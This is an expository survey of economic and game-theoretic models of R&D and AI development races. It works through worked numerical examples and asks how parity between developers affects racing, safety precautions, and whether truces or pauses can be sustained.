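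Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985) also found that both firms in a two-stage race speed up when the laggard catches up. The effect of breaking an initial tie is less clear. In most of the simulations where both firms stayed in the race, the firm that moved ahead sped up because it was closer to the prize, while its rival slowed down. Losing parity may therefore slow only the laggard.

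### Neck-and-neck industries

A patent race ends when a firm wins the patent, but AI developers follow each model with another. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) studies this kind of continuing innovation. Each industry in the paper's model has two firms, which are either level (neck and neck) or one step apart.

Fiercer price competition speeds up research by level firms and slows it down for laggards. Level firms that compete fiercely on price earn very little, so each has a strong motive to get ahead and escape the competition. A laggard has less reason to catch up, because doing so would only lead to a price war.

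Suppose that one step of progress halves a firm's costs, and that a laggard can copy the leader at a rate of 0.2 without doing any research. If level firms collude fully on price, each innovates at a rate of 0.53, while a laggard's research adds 0.42 to its rate of copying. Without collusion, each level firm innovates at a rate of 0.82 and a laggard's research adds 0.29, so collusion on price reduces research by level firms but doesn't end it.

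In Fershtman and Gandal's work on partial collusion, by contrast, a price agreement leads firms to spend more on competing in other ways. The results differ because Aghion and colleagues assume that collusion stops once one firm gets ahead, so an innovator gives up its share of the cartel's profits. An agreement that pays firms only while they stay level might slow a race that an ordinary price agreement would speed up.

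The model can produce an inverted-U, in which innovation rises and then falls as competition becomes fiercer. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to innovate, so industries tend to stay level, and more competition increases innovation. When competition is fierce, level firms soon separate and laggards are slow to catch up, so industries spend most of their time with one firm ahead, and more competition reduces innovation. In the numerical example, the firms are level 37% of the time with full collusion and 23% without it.

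To test the theory, Aghion and colleagues studied 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, grouped into 17 industries, with 354 yearly observations between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited, and treated high profit margins as a sign of weak competition. Because innovation can also affect competition, they also used changes in competition caused by government policy, such as privatizations and the European single market. They found that innovation followed an inverted U as competition increased, peaking at a profit margin of about 5% of sales.

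The inverted-U describes the effect of competition, not parity. The more relevant finding for parity is that industries with small technology gaps produced more patents at every level of competition and had a steeper inverted-U. But Aghion and colleagues measured the technology gap as the average distance of an industry's firms from its most productive one, so an industry with two tied leaders and many weak followers would count as uneven.

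They also found wider technology gaps in more competitive industries, which suggests that fierce competition tends to destroy parity. Vickers reached a similar conclusion for a series of patent races. If firms compete hard on price, the one with lower costs wins every new patent and becomes increasingly dominant. With milder competition and modest innovations, the firm behind wins the next patent, so the lead keeps switching between firms.

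Later work gives the inverted-U only partial support. Hashmi (2013), in a paper also called *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among American manufacturers. Hashmi suggested that the British results might differ because British industries were more neck and neck, and found some evidence that they were, but noted that differences in the data might also be responsible. Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”*, reanalyzed the British data and found the inverted-U again, but showed that it was sensitive to the assumption that all industries follow the same curve. In an earlier draft, Gelman also questioned whether trends in patents are a good measure of innovation.

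Even if the inverted-U is real, neck-and-neck rivalry might not be the cause. *Reconciling the Original Schumpeterian Model with the Observed Inverted-U Relationship* (2018) derives one from credit markets. When competition is low and profits are high, untalented innovators imitate talented ones, making it hard for the talented to borrow. More competition drives the imitators away.

### What these theories leave out

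Effort in these models means research spending or the speed of progress, which are not the same as risk. A firm that works harder might run more safety tests as well as train larger models. Racing harder increases the danger if it takes staff and time away from safety, or if capabilities advance before anyone understands how to control them. Predicting when that happens requires a model in which developers choose how much care to take, as they do in models of AI races.

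The theories also don't include a disaster that harms every competitor. A firm that loses a patent race loses the prize and what it spent, however carelessly the winner behaved. An AI developer that loses to a careless rival could also be harmed by the rival's accident, which gives it a reason for restraint that firms in these theories lack.

Most of these models assume that rivals cannot agree to slow down. In their first model, Fudenberg and colleagues assumed that a firm that stops research can never restart, to exclude the effects of repeated play. Aghion and colleagues let level firms cooperate on price but not on research. The high effort at parity in these models is therefore evidence of how rivals behave without an agreement, not of whether they could reach one.

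### Would equals prefer a truce?

If rivals spend the most on racing at parity, equals should have the most to gain from stopping. If the two firms in the Tullock contest cut their effort to a token amount and keep the same chances of winning, each saves what it would have spent, which is 25 at parity, 18.75 when one is three times as able and 9 when it is nine times as able. Grossman and Shapiro also concluded that cooperation is most likely to raise joint profits when the firms would otherwise compete intensely.

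But when a rival is barely trying, a firm can almost guarantee a win by spending slightly more. At parity, this raises its expected profit from 50 to nearly 100, so no truce can hold in a single contest. Suppose instead that the firms start a new contest every period and race forever after any breach. A firm with a chance p of winning gets pV per period from the truce. If it cheats, it gets V once and then p²V in each later period, so it keeps to the truce if its discount factor is at least 1/(1 + p).

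The weaker firm is harder to keep in the truce. The minimum discount factor needed to sustain the truce is 0.67 at parity, 0.80 when one firm is three times as able as the other, and 0.91 when it is nine times as able. If the firms divide the prize in the way that best sustains the truce, the minimum falls to 0.73 and 0.85 in the two unequal cases, which is still higher than at parity. In this repeated contest, equally able firms therefore race hardest when they have no agreement, but they also find an agreement easiest to keep.

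That result holds only if every contest starts afresh. If a lead carries over, the truce can fail even between equals. Suppose both firms are four steps from the finish in the race with a prize of 100, where taking one step in a period costs 5 and taking two costs 12. If both go fast, they finish in two periods and each expects 50 − 24 = 26. If both go slowly, they finish in four periods and each expects 50 − 20 = 30. But if one secretly takes two steps while the other takes one, it can finish in the next period, before its rival can catch up, and earn 100 − 24 = 76. The rival's threat to race in response doesn't deter this, because by the time it discovers the cheating it has already lost.

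Somewhat faster monitoring doesn't solve this problem. Halving the delay halves the lead that a cheating firm can gain before its rival notices, but in the model of Fudenberg and colleagues it also halves the lead at which the rival gives up. Cheating would no longer be worthwhile if the rival could match the extra step immediately, or if falling behind were less final. Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a laggard can still have some hope when discovery is uncertain enough, and in Vickers's example a firm that falls one stage behind still expects to gain a little. A cheated firm's threat to race is more credible when it has a better chance of recovering, so the possibility of leapfrogging can help level rivals keep an agreement, although it also keeps laggards racing when there is no agreement.

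In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader offers discoveries in exchange for restraint. In Grossman and Shapiro's, however, sharing research lets the laggard catch up, and both firms then work harder on whatever the agreement doesn't cover. In some of their simulations, a joint venture for the first stage of research left the firms worse off than open rivalry, because it guaranteed a tied race in the second stage. The firms could avoid this by coordinating the second stage as well. AI developers who shared their discoveries without also limiting how fast they built on them could make the race faster.

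## Models of a single AI race: how the size of the lead affects caution

A model for studying caution has to let developers choose how careful to be, and everyone in it has to suffer if the winner was careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) meets both requirements, and several later models build on it.

In the model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c, which stands for its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its system first. That system works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

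A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

### How much safety a lead buys

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team is ahead of the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by going just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, since that is the chance that its system works. Losing is worth (1 − e)s, the chance that the leader's system works times the value of a rival's success. The laggard therefore lets the leader win if

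(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level it can without losing, which is Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e.

| | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.2, enmity 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Lead of 0.2, enmity 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Exact parity, any enmity above 0 | 0 | 100% |

At parity, the teams undercut each other on safety, much as two firms undercut each other on price until it equals cost. If both choose a safety level of 0.5, either can win for certain by dropping to 0.49, and the same is true at every level above zero.

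The lead in this model is measured in precautions, not months or benchmark points. A rival could erase a lead of 0.2 by dropping a fifth of all possible precautions. If skipping tests saves a lot of time, the lead may be small by this measure even when the rival looks far behind on benchmarks.

In this model, parity leaves neither team room for unilateral restraint, but it gives both a reason to want an agreement. With enmity of 1, two equal teams get nothing from racing and would get 0.5 each if both were completely safe. With a lead of 0.2, complete safety by both would raise the leader's payoff from 0.2 to 1, but the laggard would get nothing either way and so has no reason to sign. Equal teams would still be tempted to break an agreement, because either could get almost 1 instead of 0.5 by trimming its precautions slightly.

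### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know less. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely. A larger μ means that skill matters more and corner-cutting matters less.

If no team knows any capability, even its own, all n teams choose the same safety level. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance at s = μ/(en). If each team knows only its own capability x, a similar argument gives s = x/(en − e + 1), so stronger teams are more careful. These are the chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1:

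| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Teams know nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Teams know only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Teams know everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can see when cutting corners is worthwhile. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. When all capabilities are public, a strong team will also take risks if it sees a rival close behind.

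Whether disaster is more likely when capabilities are public or private depends on the model's parameters. With two teams, μ of 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when they are private. Armstrong and colleagues found only one general rule, that the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This rule has little practical use, since developers can hardly avoid learning how good their own models are.

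### When luck decides part of the race

The certainty of disaster at parity depends on an extreme assumption, that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a contest in which the weaker side sometimes gets lucky. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, its chance of beating a rival with score k′ is

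e^(mk) / (e^(mk) + e^(mk′)),

where e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. The number m measures how decisive a small advantage is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

At parity, cutting safety by ε now raises a state's chance of winning by only mε/4. The gain balances the added risk when each state's safety level is 2 divided by m times enmity. With enmity of 1 and m of 5, for example, equals choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0. Solving the same model for unequal states gives these chances of disaster:

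| | Parity | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The higher score always wins | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Decisive race (m = 10) | 80% | 76% | 18% |
| Less decisive race (m = 5) | 60% | 58% | 17% |

When luck affects the outcome, a small lead adds very little safety. In the bottom row, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.48, compared with 0.40 in a tie, but its less careful rival still wins 42% of the time. Safety in this model therefore depends much less on whether the developers are tied or one is narrowly ahead than on how decisive the race is.

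Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as the path to the technology becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing key results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily to move quickly. By this reasoning, parity among AI developers is most dangerous if they think they know how to build a far more powerful system and only need to build it first.

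Luck also changes the effect of knowing rivals' capabilities. In one of the paper's examples, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only if m is above about 6. Below that, openness mainly lets distant rivals learn that they are far apart, so they relax. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the United States, believing itself behind, built long-range missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. They use the space race to illustrate the opposite effect. The United States learned from the launch of Sputnik in 1957 that it was a close second, and it rushed to launch its own satellite, which it did four months later. Both cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't test it, and whether AI developers should be more open with each other remains disputed.

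Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's precautions affect the risk. In those races, each side takes less care because part of the benefit of its precautions goes to its rival. They seem closer to AI in 2026, when several companies run powerful models at the same time.

### Four situations

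In both of these models, the worst outcome is no worse than losing to a hated rival. Roussel and colleagues drop this limit. In their model, described earlier, each state loses C in a disaster, and C can be many times the value of winning. They also replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and pausing. A state that pauses slows down and makes its system completely safe, but it can still win.

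Plotting C against the capability gap gives four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. With the winner taking everything and their technological uncertainty σ at 0.1, their formulas put the boundaries here:

| Gap | Both race (Preemption) | Either both race or both pause (Trust) | Leader pauses, laggard races (Subversion) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |
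|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (parity) | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

**Preemption.** If a state races while an equally matched rival pauses, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%. If C is 1, this is worth the added risk, because the expected payoff is 0.57 from racing and 0.50 from pausing. Pausing is even less attractive when the rival races, so both states race.

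If C is 3, the two states are in a trust game. Each would rather join a pause than race while an equal rival pauses, because racing then is worth only 0.33. But a state that pauses while its rival races has only an 18% chance of winning and is still exposed to any disaster the rival causes, so it expects −0.19, compared with −0.03 if it races too.

With a gap of 0.2, a leader that pauses while the laggard races still wins 62% of the time and avoids causing a disaster itself. Racing against a pausing leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. At moderate values of C, the result is therefore subversion, in which the leader pauses despite the handicap and the laggard races despite the risk of disaster.

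**Safe Harmony.** When C is high enough, both states pause and need not trust each other to do so. At parity, C must be very high, because each state must be willing to pause even if its rival races.

By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a mutual race is hardest to escape at a gap of about 0.13, where it is the only equilibrium for any C below 3.1. They write that Preemption dominates near parity, which is right for low values of C, but when C is 2.5, exact equals could agree to pause. At that same C, the laggard would refuse to pause if the gap were 0.1, and the leader would race in response, while at a gap of 0.2 the leader would pause by itself. A narrow lead can therefore be worse than either a tie or a comfortable lead, because it gives the laggard a reason to gamble without making the leader feel safe.

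*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rival states, examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned to control its risks. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize it, a larger gap between the states lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Subversion shows how this could happen, since a trailing state that can't accept losing has little to gain from being careful.

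### How much depends on the assumed 15% risk

All these numbers depend on an assumed 15% chance that a state that wins by racing loses control of its system. Roussel and colleagues base the figure on surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction is often around 5%, and in one large survey between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction. These are opinions about the future of AI in general, and none measures how much riskier racing is than pausing.

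Changing the figure at parity, with everything else the same, moves the boundaries as follows:

| Chance that a racing winner loses control | A mutual pause can last if C is above | A mutual race can't last if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

A higher risk makes equally matched states more willing to pause together but less willing to pause alone. The second effect comes from how the model defines racing. A state that accepts twice the risk also gets twice the boost in speed, so a rival that pauses alone falls further behind. If racing were twice as risky but no faster, both thresholds would fall, to 0.3 and 3.1.

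Changing the figure therefore changes the size of the Trust region but doesn't remove the split between pausing alone and pausing together. The size of the region also depends on luck, as in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the thresholds at parity drop from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 2.2.

Nobody can observe C either, so each state acts on what it believes C to be. Roussel and colleagues take public warnings by researchers, opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes as signs that the perceived cost is rising, but they think the room for a pause is currently limited.

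### Equals who deploy at an expected loss

If C is high enough, the states in that model always pause. By contrast, Tan (2026) concludes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on whether equal rivals deploy a dangerous system.

Deploying costs I, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is safe, there is a prize of V, of which the side that comes second gets a share S. If it isn't, both sides lose D. The expected payoffs are

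- for deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I;
- for waiting while the rival deploys: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The disaster term, D, appears in both lines and cancels out, so deploying first is better whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose the prize is 50, deployment costs 10, the system is safe with probability 0.8, a disaster costs 400, and second place is worth nothing. The side that deploys first expects 40 − 80 − 10 = −50, while the side that waits expects −80, so each would rather deploy even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 12.5 to 112.5, and if a disaster cost 800, the upper limit would rise to 212.5.

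The calculation is correct, but it assumes that if one side waits, the other deploys at once with the same risk. Tan discusses a model by researchers at RAND, an American research organization, in which both players can hold back. In that model, cooperation is stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the RAND model describes the choice before a race starts, whereas *Strategic Preemption* describes a race already under way.

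Adding the possibility that both sides wait changes the result. Suppose each gets 0 in that case, and that if both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first:

| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −80, −50 |
| **A deploys** | −50, −80 | −65, −65 |

This is a trust game, and the size of the disaster matters again. If the disaster meant a loss of 100 instead of 400, deploying while the rival waits would yield 10, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Tan's result is therefore best read as describing equals who no longer trust each other to wait. It doesn't show that equals can't agree to wait, and a race that has already begun can still slow down if each side can see the other slowing down.

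Mistrust of a rival's competence makes this harder. If A thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 but B's with probability 0.7, A's expected loss from waiting while B deploys is 120 instead of 80. The difference grows with the size of the disaster, so the developer that fears AI most can be the most eager to deploy first. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Two developers with equally capable models can each believe that they are the safer one.

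### More rivals are not the same as closer rivals

Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams usually increase the danger. When capabilities are public, extra teams do this only by narrowing the capability gap between the top two. If that gap stays the same, adding teams does not change how careful the leader is. The average gap with n teams is μ/(n + 1), so going from two teams to five halves it.

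In other models, the number of firms matters even when none has a lead. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. If the same total resources are spread among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and AGI, if it arrives, is more likely to lead to disaster.

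Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms. With fewer firms than this, a firm expects to gain by reaching AGI, but with more, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A firm suffers from a rival's disaster whether or not it joins the race, so it may as well try to win. The reasoning is the same as in Tan's model, but here it depends on the number of firms.

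Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when the number of firms is below the critical number, they can also lower the risk of disaster, because each firm can do more safety work and still move faster. A limit on computing power could therefore make an industry with few firms less safe.

Dividing fixed resources among more labs changes both the number of labs and the size of each. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separated these changes by giving every lab the same computing power however many labs there are. Each lab chooses what share of it to spend on making its AI more capable, and the labs are always level in equilibrium. With two labs, each spends 11%. With three, each spends 50%, and with four or five, each spends 95%, the most the model allows. As the number of labs grows, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%.

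Each added lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from. In Gan's main version, it also reduces each lab's share of the total danger, so each lab gives less weight to the danger it creates. If each new lab instead adds its own full danger to the total, individual labs may slow down as others enter, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, up to five labs. The percentages are illustrative, because Gan chose the settings so that three racing labs would spend 50% and face a 75% risk, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

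Gan also considers labs that publish every discovery about capabilities immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each slows to the pace that would be best for all the labs together. When parity is temporary, labs race because one of them might pull ahead, and permanent parity removes that incentive. Gan acknowledges that in practice labs publish late and keep some research private, and that publishing also helps foreign rivals.

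### What changes if the rivals can respond

In most of these models, each side chooses its speed or level of care once, for the whole race. Gan's labs, for example, can't change their research share when a rival changes its own. This excludes most of what people mean by coordination, such as threatening to resume racing, inspecting a rival, or slowing down in stages.

Armstrong and colleagues don't quite keep to this assumption in their explanation. They suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium step by step, each cutting its precautions slightly in response to the others. But teams that can see and respond to each other's cuts could also reciprocate restraint, which the model doesn't allow.

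A developer can still influence its rivals within a single race if it commits before they choose. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a credible promise by one firm to move more cautiously can lead the others to slow down and leave all of them better off. Gan is less optimistic, because if one of three labs cuts its research to the level that would be best for all, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A rule that held all three to that level would reduce the risk to 6%. In Gan's model, a small cut by one lab slows its rivals only if the prize is large enough compared with what each lab would have without winning. With two labs any prize is enough, but with three it has to be more than three times as large, and with four more than eight times.

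Developers could also agree in advance to share the prize. In Tan's example, neither side would want to deploy first if second place were worth more than 37.5% of the prize. Sharing also lowers what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, because the loser is less badly off. With m = 5 in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, equally capable developers choose complete safety once enmity falls to 0.4. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* studies a promise by firms to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. When no clear leader has emerged, such a promise can in theory guarantee full safety and raise every firm's expected payoff. Firms should find it easier to agree on this promise under parity, since a firm already confident of winning has less reason to share. But somebody has to enforce the promise against the winner, who may by then be very powerful.

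To see what repeated play would add, suppose two teams run the race of Armstrong and colleagues again every period, with the same gap each time. They agree on complete safety, and after any breach they race forever. These are the lowest discount factors that keep both teams in the agreement:

| | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Lead of 0.2 | 0.50 | no value is enough |

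Repeating the race reverses the ranking found in a single race. Evenly matched developers sustain complete safety most easily when they race repeatedly, although they take no precautions when they race only once. When there is a gap, the laggard makes complete safety harder to sustain, because it loses every race under the agreement and can win one by breaking it.

The example's assumptions favor restraint between equals, because both developers survive each disaster to race again and winning one race gives no advantage in the next. A real breach could leave one developer permanently ahead. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms adjust their speed at every moment while their progress accumulates, so their model can be used to study whether equals still show restraint when a lead can last.

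## Models of AI races over time: when level rivals hold back together

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each of two firms improve its AI at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The AI's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, and sets the threshold up to which anyone can run an AI without risk. If the more capable of the two firms' AIs is above this threshold, there is a chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard rate, which can rise as the AI gets further ahead of safety. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever.

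Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability A′ earns profits at the rate e^(αA − βA′). α measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β, which is smaller, measures how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. Firms discount future profits at rate r. Development costs nothing, so the only reason to slow down is the risk of disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of playing this game. In one, both firms always race. In the other, which they call pacing, level firms advance together at speed g, the same speed as safety. A firm that is behind races until it is level, while the leader decides whether to wait. Its catching up adds no risk in this model because only the more capable firm's position affects the risk.

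### Three levels of risk

Racing from the threshold gets more dangerous the longer it lasts. Fudenberg and Koh summarize this rising danger with the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would give racing the same value, and compare it with two cutoffs. Their worked example uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
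| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

The cutoffs measure how much profit growth a firm gives up by slowing from speed 1 to speed g. If it slows alone, it loses (1 − g)α. If its rival slows too, it regains (1 − g)β because the rival takes fewer of its customers, leaving a net loss of (1 − g)(α − β). Between the two cutoffs, the danger is great enough to justify slowing down together but not alone. This range has width (1 − g)β, so it is wider the more each firm's progress harms the other's profits.

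In the example, the effective hazard is 0.9, which is between the cutoffs. Per unit of initial profit rate, permanent pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 0.400 to each of two level firms, and permanent racing is worth 1/(r − α + β + 0.9) = 0.345. So both firms prefer pacing, but either outcome can last.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because firms then need to slow down less. If the hazard rate is a constant 0.9 above the threshold and g rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. Patience matters less than in cartel theory, and with a constant hazard rate it doesn't affect the cutoffs. If the hazard rises during a race, patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous part, so they are more willing to pace.

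Fudenberg and Koh proved that when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms are impatient enough, level firms race forever in every equilibrium, including those in which they reward or punish past behavior.

Cooperation is not always safe. In the middle range, if r plus a constant hazard rate is below α, two firms can both earn more by taking turns than by pacing. One races past the threshold while the other waits, then they swap. The threat of a permanent race keeps each firm to its turn. Rivals who cooperate only for profit might choose this arrangement, even though it exposes everyone to a disaster that pacing would avoid.

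### Why the ability to respond matters

Suppose the hazard rate is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, and two level firms have to choose their speeds once and for all. The payoffs, again per unit of initial profit, would be:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.256, 0.417 |
| **A races** | 0.417, 0.256 | 0.345, 0.345 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that races while its rival paces gains more from its growing lead than it loses from the danger it creates, so its payoff rises from 0.400 to 0.417. If the rival can see the sprint and respond immediately, the game becomes a trust game, because sprinting then leads to a race between equals, which gives the firm only 0.345, less than the 0.400 it had when both paced.

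In the model, the rival's response doesn't add to the danger, because the firm that broke away first is still at least as capable and alone determines the risk. The response hurts that firm only by taking some of its profits. Retaliation among AI developers therefore wouldn't endanger everybody in the model, but only because the model ignores the risk from the second-best system.

If the constant hazard rate is above 1, a secret sprint isn't worthwhile even if the rival never responds. At 1.2, for example, racing forever against a pacing rival is worth 0.370, less than the 0.400 from pacing. Level firms can then keep pacing without threatening to retaliate.

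### When a leader slows down alone

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a leader that is exactly on the safety threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the leader paces at speed 0.5 while the rival races, the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. The leader's gain from pacing depends on what the rival does next.

If the rival then paces too, the leader gets 0.370 from slowing down, compared with 0.345 from racing. But if the rival keeps racing, the leader has to race again as well and gets only 0.3396 instead of 0.3448. While the leader was pacing, its own progress added 1 to its profit growth and its rival's progress subtracted 1, so its profits did not grow. If it had raced, they would have grown at rate 1. Pacing avoided an effective hazard of 0.9, but that didn't quite make up for the lost growth.

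The difference is small, but it means the leader can't change a racing equilibrium by setting an example. The leader has to expect its restraint to change what the rival does after catching up.

Above the upper cutoff, a leader is willing to slow down for a while even if its rival always races, because the safety it gains is worth more than the growth it loses. This unilateral restraint depends on having a lead. If two firms are exactly level and only one slows down, the other is still at the frontier, so the firm that slowed down loses profits without reducing the danger.

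### When a leader keeps its lead

A leader that paces gives up its advantage, because it secures the laggard's restraint by letting the laggard catch up, whereas the leader in Stafford and Trager's model does so by sharing discoveries. Under pacing, the larger the lead, the more the leader gives up and the longer it waits for the laggard to join it in restraint.

Suppose the leader is on the threshold and ahead by G. It takes G/(1 − g) units of time for the laggard to draw level, and giving up the lead is worth

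1/b + (P − 1/b) · e^(−bG/(1 − g)),

where P is the value of pacing between equals and b = r + β − gα. In the example, P is 0.4 and b is 3. As G grows, the value falls from 0.4 toward one third, and at some point it drops below the value of racing forever. With a constant hazard rate above the threshold, the leader's best choice is always either to start pacing at once or never to do so. These are the largest leads it will give up:

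| Hazard rate above the threshold | Largest lead the leader gives up | Leader's profits at that lead, compared with the laggard's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.1 times |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 1.5 times |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 2.4 times |
| 1 or more | Any lead | – |

In the middle range of risk, a leader gives up its lead if it is small but keeps it if it is large. This supports the prediction that closely matched developers find it easier to hold back together. The parameters are illustrative, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

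Firms also have less reason to hold back the further they have gone past the threshold, because the leader must then pause completely while safety catches up, and the danger continues during the pause. At a constant hazard rate of 0.9, even two exactly level firms prefer to race forever once they are more than about 0.06 above the threshold. Two racing firms would cover that distance in 0.12 units of time. An agreement that would have worked early in the race may therefore fail later, even if the firms' relative positions and the hazard rate stay the same.

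If risk rises gradually, a leader above the threshold sometimes does best to race a little further before pausing. An observer who saw only this further racing could mistake it for a refusal to slow down.

### Laggards that gamble

In reality, a laggard might deploy something more dangerous than anything the leader has deployed. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) allows for this. In its model, two states gain technical knowledge over time, partly by chance, so the laggard can catch up with or overtake the leader. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a safer but weaker version, or deploy a stronger version that is more likely to cause a disaster for both.

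High enmity makes a gap between the states dangerous, but only if the trailing state is close enough to have a real chance of winning by cutting corners. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up and those who are level can win honestly, but a runner slightly behind may be tempted to cheat. Roussel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about narrow leads with a model in which states choose only once.

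Safety research also has less certain benefits here than in Fudenberg and Koh's model. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a form of risk compensation, in which making a powerful version of a technology somewhat safer can persuade a state to deploy it instead of a weaker one, and this can raise the total risk. Further safety improvements reliably reduce the danger only when the technology is already fairly safe.

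### What a secret sprint is worth

In the version described so far, each firm sees the other's progress immediately. To represent unreleased models, Fudenberg and Koh added a monitoring lag L, the time between an advance and its release. Until release, a model earns nothing, creates no risk and is invisible to the rival.

If two firms are pacing and one secretly switches to full speed, it gains L(1 − g) on its rival before the rival can notice. The rival then races too, but both firms have the same top speed, so the firm that cheated keeps its lead until a disaster happens.

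In the example, with a constant hazard rate of 0.9 above the threshold, a sprint followed by a race is worth

0.417 − 0.072 · e^(−2.4L).

This value rises from 0.345 with no lag, which is an open race between equals, to 0.417 with an endless lag, which is a race against a rival that never responds. Pacing is worth 0.400, and the two are equal at a lag of about 0.61. With a shorter lag the firms are in a trust game, and with a longer one they are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

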